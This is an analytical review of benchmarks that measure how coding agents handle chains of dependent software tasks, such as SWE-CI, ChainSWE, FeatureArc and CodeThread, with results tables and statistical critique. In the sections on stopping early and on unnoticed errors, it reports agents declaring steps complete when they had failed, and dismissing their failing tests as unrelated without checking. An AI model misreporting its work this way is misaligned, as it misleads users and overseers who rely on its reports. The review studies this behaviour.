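The steps in these benchmarks are small by the standards of current agents. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gives agents two to four hours for each step. It has 69 tasks with 574 steps in nine programming languages. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for Lua 5.1 and then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5. Other tasks add features, move old applications to newer frameworks or make libraries faster. The hidden tests come from official test suites where possible, which reduces the risk of penalising an agent for a reasonable reading of the instructions.

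Here, after a failed step, the agent continues from whatever code it has and may repair earlier mistakes. Most steps also test behaviour from earlier steps. Nine models attempted each task four times.

| Model | Attempts that passed every step | Tasks solved in at least one of four attempts | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
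| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 21.7% | 37.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 13.9% |

Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Still, models completed whole tasks more often than their step pass rates would suggest. If Opus 5.5 had an independent 56.8% chance of passing each step of an eight-step task, it would complete only about 1% of tasks. It completed 18.5%, so its successes are concentrated in certain tasks.

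Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and only 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. Inherited mistakes must explain part of this gap, because most steps retest earlier work. But differences in difficulty alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that in 40% of runs the task suits the model, which passes each step 80% of the time, and that in the other 60% it passes each step 5% of the time, regardless of earlier results. The pass rate would then be 74% after a success and 14% after a failure. A run from reference code could separate these explanations, and Zeng and colleagues list one as future work.

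Their detailed results for one task show that the pass rate depends heavily on the step. The agent writes a program that processes Ethereum transactions and updates it for 14 successive versions of the network's rules. Of 36 runs, between 13 and 16 passed each of the first seven steps, and 10 to 12 passed each of the next four. The last three steps, which add new kinds of transaction and new cryptographic functions, had 6, 3 and 6 passes. At least three runs therefore passed the final step after failing the previous one, so the difficulty of the new rules must account for part of the decline.

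The headline figures also include failures that have little to do with maintainability. In the tasks about making libraries faster, an agent has to beat the reference solution's speed, and 88% of the failed steps produced correct output but were too slow. Upgrading a program through successive versions is closer to a follow-on test, and agents completed only 2.9% of those attempts. Even in these tasks, the first step can be so large that an agent may fail long before its design affects later steps. The reference interpreter for the first PHP version in one task has about 37,000 lines.

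### Stopping early and reporting success

Lack of time rarely caused steps to fail, since only 12% of failed steps ran to within five minutes of the limit. To find out why agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final messages from 2,157 steps, without telling it which model had written them or whether the steps had passed.

| Final message in failed steps | Share |
|---|---|
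| reports the work as complete and mentions no problem | 52% |
| names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| gives no final report | 19% |
| cites the time limit | 3% |

An agent's report of success was only weak evidence that a step had succeeded. When an agent said it had finished and mentioned no problem, the step still failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Opus 5.5's reports were more informative, since its steps failed 26% of the time after such a report and 43% overall. For Grok 4.7, the rates were 82% and 86%.

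A user who believes these reports will request the next feature on top of faulty code. Agents often stopped once the program passed the public tests or their own tests, which can reflect the same misunderstanding of the requirements as the code. In a task about laying out web pages, Fable 5.1's program passed all the public tests but got the size of some elements wrong. Only two public tests covered that kind of layout, compared with 22 hidden ones. In another task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed that its program returned an invalid number where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

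## Agents working through recorded project histories

Researchers invented the requirements in SlopCodeBench and EvoCode-Bench, which may not resemble changes to real software. The history of a public project is another source of requirements, because its developers have already recorded what they changed and in what order, often with tests. The paired benchmarks of Pan and colleagues and of Cuadron and Gupta draw on such histories, as do several others.

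### From commits to a chain

Suppose the history of the receipt program contains five commits:

1. Cut the tax on books to 5%.
2. Correct a spelling mistake in the manual.
3. Add refunds.
4. Move the refund code to another folder.
5. Refund the tax on books at the 5% rate.

The benchmark's builders first select the changes, keeping commits 1, 3 and 5. They leave out commits 2 and 4 because those don't alter what the program does, so no test of its behaviour can show whether an agent has made them.

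The builders then write a specification for each change, because a commit message such as "fix refunds" is too vague to work from. They often have a language model write it from the developers' code, tests and discussions. They run the developers' tests before and after each change to identify which tests check new behaviour and which catch regressions. Finally, they apply the developers' changes in order and rerun the tests after each one to confirm that the whole chain can be completed.

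This replay can fail because the builders have left some commits out. For example, if commit 4 moved a file that commit 5 edits, commit 5 won't apply to code that lacks commit 4. Wang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent avoid this in their FeatureArc benchmark by working backwards. They take the final version of the project, remove the selected changes to get the starting code, and then put them back one at a time, keeping all the other changes in place throughout.

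### Restoring the developers' code

A benchmark built from a project's history tests an agent's own code only if the agent has to keep that code for the next task. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) has 48 tasks drawn from seven Python projects. In each task, an agent must turn one release into the next, using the release notes and the discussions they link to. The developers edited an average of 21 files per task. GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty tasks.

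Every task in SWE-EVO starts from a release that the developers wrote, so no agent builds on its own work. The lower score reflects larger tasks rather than worse starting code. The tasks that no agent solved combined an average of 14.8 pull requests, compared with 1.7 for the easiest group. Le and colleagues note that their score for partial progress does not measure maintainability.

Results also depended heavily on the harness. GLM-4.7 scored 39.6% in SWE-agent but only 4.2% in OpenHands. The 39.6% comes from the paper's results table, although its summary gives GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result.

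### Whether later success measures maintainability

In *SWE-CI*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that one can measure maintainability by tracking how many tests a program passes as it evolves. Their benchmark has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. Each task uses two versions of a repository, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agent has to change the older version until it passes the newer version's tests.

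Two agents running the same model work for up to 20 rounds instead of going through the 71 commits. In each round, the "architect" reads the tests that the current code fails, looks for the causes, and writes up to five requirements, which the "programmer" then implements. Neither agent may run the tests, but the benchmark runs them after each round and gives the architect the new list of failures.

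After each round, the benchmark calculates how far the code has come. Let n(c) be the number of tests that code c passes, with c₀ for the older version and c\* for the newer one. The normalised change is:

- a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / [n(c\*) − n(c₀)] if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)
- a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] / n(c₀) otherwise

A value of 1 means that the code passes every test, 0 means no net progress, and −1 means that the agent has broken every test that used to pass. The EvoScore is a weighted average over all N rounds:

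EvoScore = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

If γ is greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Suppose the older version passes 80 tests and the newer one 100, and two agents work for three rounds:

| | Tests passed after rounds 1, 2, 3 | Normalised change | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90, 95, 95 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Agent B | 84, 90, 100 | 0.20, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

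Agent A is ahead when all rounds count equally, but agent B is ahead when later rounds count double. Chen and colleagues reason that an agent whose early code is easy to extend will do better later, so a high γ should reward maintainable code. But agent B may be ahead only because it is slower and better at hard problems. As γ increases, the EvoScore approaches the normalised change in the last round, which is just the share of the work the agent has finished.

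The rounds also don't add new requirements, because the tests are fixed from the start and the architect decides what to request first. Chen and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first four rounds, and they suggest that the easier requirements came first. If so, progress would slow even if the code stayed easy to change. A paired test could settle this, but it would be hard to build because each agent takes its own route, and the developers' history contains no version that matches an agent's code after, say, round 3.

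The results look more like a measure of ability. Among 20 models from eight companies, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and Anthropic's Claude Opus models led throughout. Most models completed fewer than half the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, got through more than half the tasks without breaking a passing test, and most managed this in fewer than a quarter. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but chance would produce about 10.

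Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' finished code with the developers'. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than the developers on Pylint, a tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on the Maintainability Index and changed fewer lines. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers wrote the extra lines to improve the code's structure. That may be true of some lines, but the developers also spent months making changes that the tests may not check, which the agents had no reason to make. The Maintainability Index is also a poor guide to the effort a later change will take.

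### Counting one mistake several times

Comparing an agent's success on its own code with its success on the developers' code is more informative. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SWE-Milestone*, using a benchmark they first called *EvoClaw*. They consider single commits too small for good tasks and whole releases too large, so they group commits into milestones, each with one development goal.

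The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. A graph records which milestones depend on which, and an agent can begin a milestone once it has submitted the work that the milestone depends on. In the receipt program, refunding books at the 5% rate depends on both the book tax and the refund feature, which an agent could add in either order.

When each milestone started from the developers' code, the models scored more than 80%. When agents built on their own code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 38.0%, and no agent fully solved more than 13.4% of the milestones. The largest fall was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%.

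Part of this gap may come from the way the score treats old mistakes. For each milestone, it combines two measures:

- recall = new-behaviour tests passed / all new-behaviour tests
- precision = (new-behaviour tests passed + 1) / (new-behaviour tests passed + regression tests broken + 1)
- score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 new-behaviour tests and 6,218 regression tests. If an agent passes all 17 but an error from an earlier milestone makes 100 regression tests fail, recall is 1, precision is 18/118 = 0.15, and the score is 0.26. The paper counts a regression test as broken if it passes at the milestone's start state and fails on the agent's code. If the start state is the developers' version, as the definition suggests, an unrepaired error lowers the score of every later milestone that uses the tests it breaks.

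Deng and colleagues found that cumulative recall grew steadily while cumulative precision levelled off. They conclude that agents can still add features but can't stop regressions from accumulating. A few old errors could produce the same pattern without any new regressions. The paper's analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 supports this explanation, because failures inherited from earlier milestones made up a growing share of the model's errors. Old errors affect recall less, and in Claude Code the model still passed 56% of the new-behaviour tests while building on its own code.

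Deng and colleagues also found that, midway through a sequence, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than for the same milestones in isolation. This was probably because they already knew the repository. Their effort rose towards the end, when they had more errors to deal with.

*Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap. Its benchmark, SWE-STEPS, has 168 chains of 3 to 11 pull requests from six Python projects. Success rates were up to 20 percentage points higher when agents handled each pull request in isolation, starting from the developers' code, than in two more realistic settings. In those settings, an agent receives the requests either one after another in a single conversation or all at once in one document.

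Here too, a mistake can count against the agent more than once, because the tests for earlier pull requests still apply to later ones. Shastry and colleagues built each chain from the pull requests in a given period, and only 48.7% of the chains contain pull requests that depend on each other. In the rest, a later task may hardly involve the agent's earlier code.

*SWE-CHAIN* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses whole releases, as SWE-EVO does, but each upgrade starts from the agent's own version of the previous release. It has 155 upgrades in 12 chains, from Python packages such as Flask and pytest. To avoid counting an old mistake again, a test counts as broken only if it passed on the agent's previous version and fails on its new one.

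Across nine combinations of model and harness, agents passed an average of 44.8% of the tests for each chain's upgrades, with a precision of 65.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing 60.8% with a precision of 80.6%. These scores were measured after agents had one chance to repair any program that couldn't run the tests at all, for example because of a failed import. Without this repair, average precision was 54.0%, so a good part of the apparent damage came from faults that agents could fix once they saw the error message. Lam and colleagues did not run the same upgrades from the developers' releases, so their results don't show how much building on their own code lowered the agents' scores.

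### Patches that change too little or too much

*CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) examined how one bug fix affects the next. It collected 100 chains of bugs from 54 Python projects. Nearly all the chains are three bugs long, and the developers' fixes within each chain involve overlapping files, functions or classes. Seven models attempted each bug both in a repository with the developers' fixes for the earlier bugs and in one with the model's own fixes.

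On average, the models fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from the developers' fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own. The table shows the success rate for the first, second and third bugs in a chain.

| Model and earlier fixes | Bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, developers' fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.5, its own fixes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, developers' fixes | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% |
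| Claude Opus 4.7, its own fixes | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, developers' fixes | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its own fixes | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

For bug 1, both runs start from identical code, and the rates are almost equal. Later bugs were slightly easier when the developers had fixed the earlier ones, so harder tasks can't explain the fall in the other rows.

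The share of chains in which a model fixed every bug fell much less, from 20.0% to 17.0%. When a model completes a chain on its own code, every fix it builds on has worked. The small difference therefore suggests that models could build on their own successful fixes almost as well as on the developers', and that most of the decline followed an earlier failure.

Jin and colleagues call a failure a chain error if the model fixed the same bug when it started from the developers' fixes to the earlier bugs. By this definition, 48% of the failures on second and third bugs were chain errors, though some of these will be due to chance rather than to the model's earlier fixes.

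The paper describes two ways in which an earlier patch can cause a chain error:

- It changes too much. In amaranth, a hardware-design library, the developers' fix edited four files. The agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those, and all eight of its tests failed.
- It changes too little. In MONAI, a medical-imaging library, the developers' fix edited five files. The agent edited only the two that the issue mentioned. A later test then failed, although the agent had made the right change for the later bug.

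Where the researchers could trace a chain error to a single file, patches that changed too little outnumbered those that changed too much by about nine to one. In 40% of the chain errors, a test of existing behaviour failed after the later fix. In another 34%, the agent produced no usable patch or the tests could not run.

Letting the agent keep its conversation from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (36.9% against 36.5%), although it helped GPT-5.5. If an agent didn't realise that an earlier fix was incomplete, remembering how it made the fix doesn't help.

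### Errors that agents don't notice

FeatureArc directly tests whether agents detect when their earlier work is wrong. It has 73 features from 53 repositories, in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Each feature grows over 2 to 10 stages. On average, 54% of the files changed in a later stage were also changed in an earlier one, so agents can't easily avoid their own code.

Wang and colleagues tested the last of their four levels of user feedback, at which the user sends the next request without commenting on earlier work. Tencent's own tests had covered only the other three.

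Ten agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but only 28.5% of the finished features worked. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the ten, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%. The decline across all ten agents is roughly what one would expect if the code never became harder to extend. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time. The average feature has 3.6 stages, so a constant rate would leave about 25% of features working (0.627 × 0.701²·⁶). The pass rate for agents with no earlier failures also showed no downward trend from the second stage to the fourth and beyond, although the runs that got that far tended to involve stronger agents and easier features.

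Agents passed a stage's new-behaviour tests 70.2% of the time after succeeding at the previous stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing it. Some features are harder than others, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, and found rates of 72.6% and 29.0%. This comparison controls for task difficulty but not for differences between agents, and weaker agents are more likely to have failed the previous stage.

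The agents' transcripts and code also show that 72.9% of the later stages that failed did so wholly or partly because of an error from an earlier stage. New regressions were much rarer. Only 3.3% of the runs whose finished feature worked had broken the project's other behaviour.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in only 50 cases and repaired it in 34 of them. In the separate benchmark by Feng and colleagues, a user reported failures, but agents still left most of them unrepaired. However, with that feedback and further clarifications, the best agent completed 72.1% of the tasks.

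The agents' own tests rarely exposed the problem. When an agent's final test passed in a stage that followed a failure, its work passed the hidden new-behaviour tests only 24.5% of the time. When an agent's final test failed, the agent described the failure as unrelated to its work or already present before it started in 321 of 367 cases. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of those 321 cases.

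Tencent has an interest in these results, because one of the ten agents runs on Hunyuan 4 Preview, an unreleased Tencent model. That agent ranked third, completing 34.2% of the features (95% range 23% to 45%). Hunyuan 4 Preview was also one of three models that labelled the transcripts, including whether an agent had noticed an error, and it scored highest for noticing errors, by a small margin. This is unlikely to have affected the main findings, because whether a stage passes depends on hidden tests. A researcher also labelled a sample without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them in 56 of 60 cases about whether the agent had noticed an error.

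### Requirements missing from the specification

Hidden tests sometimes check things the specification never mentioned. In a single task this is unfair to every agent, but in a chain of tasks it mainly hurts agents that build on their own code.

Suppose the specification for commit 3 asks for refunds, and the developers renamed the function that calculates tax while adding refunds. The hidden tests for commit 5 use the new name. An agent that starts from the developers' code will already have that name, but one that starts from its own code will fail those tests, however well it handled refunds and however easy its code is to change. A paired comparison would then show a gap unrelated to maintainability.

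Some of the patches in ChainSWE that "changed too little" may be of this kind. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a later test can depend on something nobody could have inferred from the earlier issue, but they think this explains only a small share of the failures. How they chose chains may add to the problem. They kept only those in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half the bugs starting from the developers' fixes. This removes bugs that are too hard for any agent, but not those that are easy only because the developers' earlier fix did unrequested work.

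Wang and colleagues reduce the risk by giving agents a list of the names, parameters and error messages that the tests rely on. They also examined 60 failures in which the agent's own tests had passed and appeared to cover every requirement. In 34 of them, a specification stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In another 12 the expectation could be inferred from the specifications, and in the other 14 from the original code. A single researcher made these judgements and found no expectation that was impossible to know.

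Lam and colleagues measured how much the wording matters by giving agents different specifications for the same series of pytest upgrades.

| Specification | Claude Opus 4.7: upgrade tests passed | Precision | GPT-5.5: upgrade tests passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| release notes and linked discussions | 44.5% | 8.9% | 47.4% | 9.9% |
| description of each problem | 62.6% | 7.8% | 44.5% | 9.5% |
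| the same, with general expectations and constraints | 66.1% | 88.1% | 53.4% | 92.1% |
| full detail, with acceptance criteria | 73.9% | 93.5% | 67.8% | 89.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 broke about 12 existing tests for every upgrade test it passed when it was given only a description of each problem. Adding expectations and constraints almost eliminated these regressions. The table covers only one chain, but it shows that a high regression rate can come from the request as well as the code. A benchmark with vague specifications could make any agent appear worse at maintenance than it is.

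### Memorised repositories

Public projects are also a common source of training data, so a model may already have seen the developers' solutions. ChainSWE takes its bugs from six existing datasets, including SWE-Gym, a dataset for training coding agents. Shastry and colleagues also chose their six projects from SWE-Gym. Lam and colleagues disabled web search and blocked some of the sites that host the packages' code, but these steps can't remove what a model learned in training.

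Deng and colleagues argue that the large differences between models are evidence that memorisation has little effect on their ranking, though they can't rule it out for individual milestones. Memorisation may have more effect on the comparison between isolated and continuous work. A remembered patch fits the developers' code exactly, but may not fit an agent's version if the function names or file layout differ. Memorisation could therefore raise scores on the developers' code more than on the agent's own code, and widen the gap between them. Deng and colleagues suggest using recent commits and private repositories, either of which would reduce the problem.

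### What each benchmark carries over

The results in the last column use different units, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Benchmark | What the next task inherits | After a failed task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-EVO | nothing from the agent | the next task starts from the developers' code | GPT-5.4 solves 25% of tasks |
| SWE-CI | the agent's code | failing tests guide the next round | most models complete fewer than half the tasks |
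| SWE-Milestone | code and session | the agent continues | best score 38.0%, against more than 80% in isolation |
| SWE-CHAIN | code | the agent continues, after one repair if the tests can't run | agents pass 44.8% of upgrade tests on average |
| SWE-STEPS (sequential setting) | code and conversation | the agent continues | isolated tasks overstate success by up to 20 points |
| ChainSWE | code, with or without the conversation | the agent continues | 36.5% of bugs fixed, against 58.9% from the developers' fixes |
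| FeatureArc | code and conversation | the agent continues and nobody reports the failure | 28.5% of whole features work, against 62.7% of first stages |

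## The same follow-on task on human-written and agent-written code

When agents work through a project's history, many of their later failures come from their own earlier mistakes, so these failures don't show whether an agent's working code is harder to change than a person's. Patel and colleagues compared the two more directly with a method they call CodeThread. They gave an agent the same task in two versions of a repository, one with the developers' original functions and one in which the agent had rewritten some of them. They discarded any rewritten version that failed an existing test.

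### Removing functions and having an agent restore them

CodeThread splits a task from an existing benchmark into two. If the task were to cut the tax on books in the receipt program, the steps would be:

1. The researchers delete the body of the tax function but keep its name and parameters.
2. A language model that can see the original code writes a detailed description of the function.
3. An agent writes a new body from the description.
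4. The researchers run the benchmark's hidden tests. They keep the new version only if it passes every regression test and fails every new-behaviour test, so old receipts are still right and the book tax is still to be done.
5. The agent cuts the book tax twice, starting once from the developers' function and once from its own.

The 1,377 tasks come from four benchmarks and cover 78 repositories and ten programming languages. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual consist of bug fixes, FeatBench consists of new features, and SWE-bench Pro has larger changes of several kinds. On average, the first step involved 3.5 functions and the developers' solution to the later issue changed 6.3.

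Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 each made one attempt from each version of the code. They worked in the SWE-agent harness, with a limit of 250 steps and $3 per task.

### Results by model and type of task

Step 4 removes different tasks for each model, so Patel and colleagues compare the models on the 406 tasks that remained for all four. The table shows how many percentage points the resolve rate changed when an agent started from its own functions instead of the developers'. The group sizes and the last row are calculated from the published percentages.

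| Benchmark (shared tasks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (99) | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (32) | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro (259) | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench (16) | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| all (406) | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but several of these differences are tiny. Every difference on SWE-bench Multilingual amounts to a single task. GPT-5's 12.5-point drop on FeatBench amounts to two tasks, which is too few to support the paper's suggestion that the effect may be more visible when agents add features.

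Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Pro, where three models did clearly worse on their own code. GPT-5 did not, and overall it solved 187 of the 406 tasks whether it started from its own code or the developers'. Patel and colleagues suggest that its small gaps on the SWE-bench benchmarks may partly reflect its lower success rate on the developers' code. But that rate was 46%, compared with 52 to 53% for the other models, so it was high enough to fall substantially on GPT-5's own code.

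The gaps also change when the comparison includes all of each model's remaining tasks instead of only the shared ones. Claude's gap on SWE-bench Verified shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.4, while GLM's gap on SWE-bench Multilingual grows from 3.1 to 13.8.

The next table divides the 406 shared tasks by type. The last column leaves out GLM, which had by far the largest drops on new features.

| Type of task | Claude | GPT-5 | GLM | MiniMax | Average | Average without GLM |
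|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug fix (210) | −7.6 | +0.5 | −3.8 | −5.2 | −4.0 | −4.1 |
| new feature (104) | −2.9 | −2.9 | −15.4 | −3.8 | −6.2 | −3.2 |
| refactoring (70) | −7.1 | +2.9 | −15.7 | −12.9 | −8.2 | −5.7 |
| feature and refactoring (22) | −4.5 | 0.0 | −18.2 | −4.5 | −6.8 | −3.0 |

Refactoring has the largest average gap and bug fixing the smallest. Patel and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that agents struggle with refactoring and with changes to several files. But harder tasks should lower the success rate on both human-written and agent-written code, and refactoring wasn't especially hard here. The models solved 54% of the refactoring tasks and 44% of the new features when they started from the developers' code. Without GLM, the gap for new features is smaller than the gap for bug fixes, so most of this ranking depends on one model.

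*Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports on the same two-step design and four models. Its abstract states that agent code "consistently" led to more failures, with drops of 1.0 to 13.0 points. The full results support a weaker claim, because in four of the 16 comparisons agents did at least as well on their own code as on human-written code. The workshop paper also found that agent code brought larger increases in complexity and verbosity. CodeThread's second analysis examined whether the extra complexity caused the extra failures.

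### Cases where only one version led to success

Across all the tasks that remained for each model, the experiment produced 2,517 pairs of attempts. In 454 of these pairs, the agent succeeded when it started from one version of the code but not the other. The successful attempt started from the developers' version in 292 pairs (64.3%) and from the agent's in 162.

Patel and colleagues looked for features that predict which version succeeded. They had complete data for 405 of the cases and fitted a logistic regression:

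ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the success came from the developers' version, and each x is a feature of the case. The analysis used 12 features and adjusted for the model and the benchmark. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by the odds ratio, eᵇ. A ratio above 1 means that p increases with the feature. For example, an odds ratio of 1.83 would raise a 60% probability to 73%.

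| Feature | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Agent's first version has higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| … higher cognitive complexity | 1.00 (0.67 to 1.48) |
| … higher Halstead volume | 1.03 (0.69 to 1.53) |
| … more lines of code | 0.92 (0.53 to 1.61) |
| Agent's first version changes input checks or error handling | 1.83 (1.15 to 2.92) |
| Later edit adds more lines when starting from the agent's version | 1.88 (1.02 to 3.46) |
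| Other three models solve the task more often | 1.42 (1.12 to 1.78) |

None of the four static measures of the first version helped predict the outcome. This fits the experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt, in which cleaner code didn't make an agent more likely to finish its task. But the confidence intervals are wide, partly because the four measures are correlated, so a moderate effect of complexity is still possible.

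A change to how a function checks its inputs or handles errors did predict failure on the agent's code. For instance, the original tax function might reject a negative price, while the agent's version treats it as zero. Every existing receipt would stay the same, as would most static measures of the program.

The size of the later edit is harder to interpret. Awkward starting code may require a longer edit, but an agent that has misunderstood the problem may also write more. The third predictor shows that the developers' version had a greater advantage on tasks that were easy for the other models, possibly because outcomes on hard tasks depend more on luck, whichever version the agent starts from.

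This evidence is modest. The regression's McFadden R² was 0.069, on a scale where 0 describes a model that ignores the features and values near 1 describe almost perfect predictions. With 12 unrelated features, there would be a roughly 46% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test by luck. If the threshold were divided by 12, a common correction for this, task difficulty (p = 0.003) would still pass, but the changed checks (p = 0.011) and the longer edits (p = 0.042) would not.

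### A menu option that stopped working

In one of the paper's examples, clicking an option in a web interface should open a dialog box. When the agent restored the code, it gave the option a `disabled` property that the original didn't have, and clicking the option no longer opened the box. The existing tests still passed, so the researchers kept this version.

The follow-on task called for another option. The agent left the first one unchanged and gave the new one the same property. All nine follow-on tests then failed because the dialog box never appeared. When the agent started from the developers' code, it had no faulty option to copy.

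Other examples follow the same pattern. One restored function accepts two lists, which the original rejects. Another, which moves data within a cluster of servers, prints certain errors and continues, whereas the original stops and reports the failure to the code that called it. In both cases the agent left the change in place during the later task, and a test failed because of it.

These functions aren't necessarily hard to modify. Removing the `disabled` property would take seconds once someone noticed it. The agent failed because its starting code contained a mistake that no earlier test covered. Some of the gap in CodeThread therefore comes from incorrect code, even though the researchers had removed every version with a known failure.

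### How many failures came from such changes

Patel and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to estimate how common these cases are. They started with the 292 cases in which only the developers' version led to success and set aside 30 in which the agent's functions differed from the originals only in style. For the other 262, the model judged whether the agent's original departure from the developers' code survived the later edit and whether it caused the failure.

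The departure remained unchanged in 225 of the 262 cases (86%), but the model attributed the failure to it in only 54 (21%). It classified 195 failures (74%) as unrelated and most of the rest as unclear. The 262 cases include every kind of departure, such as a different return value, so input checks and error handling alone may account for a smaller share of the failures.

A fifth may sound like a small share, but many of the other failures were probably bad luck. The paper's counts allow a rough check:

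| Agent's functions, compared with the developers' | Pairs | Succeeded only from the developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| same except for style | 364 | 30 (8%) |
| larger differences | 2,153 | 262 (12%) |

In the first row, the two versions do the same thing in almost the same way, so those 30 failures are probably due to chance. If chance failures were equally common in the second row, they would account for about 177 of the 262 failures there, and the 54 traced failures would make up most of the remaining 85. This estimate is rough because the two rows may differ in difficulty, since simple functions are easier to reproduce exactly. Still, it suggests that there may be few unexplained failures that poor structure could have caused.

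### Original code and rewritten code

In CodeThread, the agent rewrites functions from a description, but no person does the same. The "human" version is the original code, which is correct by definition because the researchers use it as the reference. A developer rewriting the functions from the same description might also have changed an input check or an error message. The experiment therefore measures the harm from replacing original code with a reconstruction, and some of that harm may occur no matter who writes the reconstruction.

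The descriptions may also cause some of the differences. If the language model writing a description leaves out the rule that a function must reject two lists, the agent may have no way to know it. The researchers could have separated this effect from the agent's own habits by asking developers to restore a sample of the functions under the same conditions.

The design also leaves the agent little to decide, because the function names, parameters and files are fixed and the description lists implementation steps. This method could never produce the receipt program that taxed the whole order, because the skeleton would already contain a function that taxes one item. In practice, agents often decide how to divide a program into parts, and CodeThread gives no evidence about whether they do that well. Patel and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that two steps are too few to show debt building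 up over many changes.

The hidden tests may also rely on details found only in the developers' original code, and the model may have seen that code during training. Both problems would favor the original code, and they also affect benchmarks built from project histories.

### The filter

Patel and colleagues accept that keeping only some of the restored versions could bias the sample, but say that the filter retained a large majority of tasks and that when a restored version solved the later issue, this was often incidental. The first claim is inconsistent with their own figures. Four models and 1,377 tasks give 5,508 possible model-task pairs, of which only 2,517 (46%) remained. On SWE-bench Verified, between 186 and 233 of the 441 tasks remained, depending on the model.

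The filter excludes bug-fix tasks when the agent has already fixed the bug. One of the paper's sample descriptions is for `_cstack`, a function in the astronomy library astropy that combines two matrices. The original has a bug that fills part of the result with ones instead of the second matrix's values. An agent that follows the description will use the second matrix, which fixes the bug before the follow-on task begins, and the researchers will have to discard the task.

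An agent's code therefore stays in the sample only if it reproduces the original bug or contains some other mistake that the new tests detect. In the second case, the issue may describe a bug that the code doesn't have, which would make the follow-on task harder than it is on the developers' version. This could exaggerate the gap on bug fixes. New features are less affected, because a restored version will rarely contain them by accident.

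### Single runs and automatic labels

The researchers ran each model once per version to limit costs, although repeated runs of the same agent can differ by several points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Most of CodeThread's shared groups have fewer than 100 tasks, so many of the figures in the first table could easily change sign in a second run.

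However, chance is a poor explanation for the overall split of 292 to 162, which would be extremely unlikely if the two versions were equally good. The cases aren't independent, since the same issue can appear once for each model, but even with a quarter as many independent cases, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Chance is also a poor explanation for GLM's 13-point drop on SWE-bench Pro. GLM solved 117 of the tasks from the developers' code and 83 from its own, a gap that would occur only about 2% of the time even if it had never solved the same task from both.

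The labels for changed input checks and error handling also came from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its input contained only the two versions of the code, so information about which version had succeeded couldn't influence the labels. Patel and colleagues repeated the regression with labels from a second model, Kimi K2.6. The odds ratio fell slightly, from 1.83 to 1.70, and remained significant (p = 0.039).

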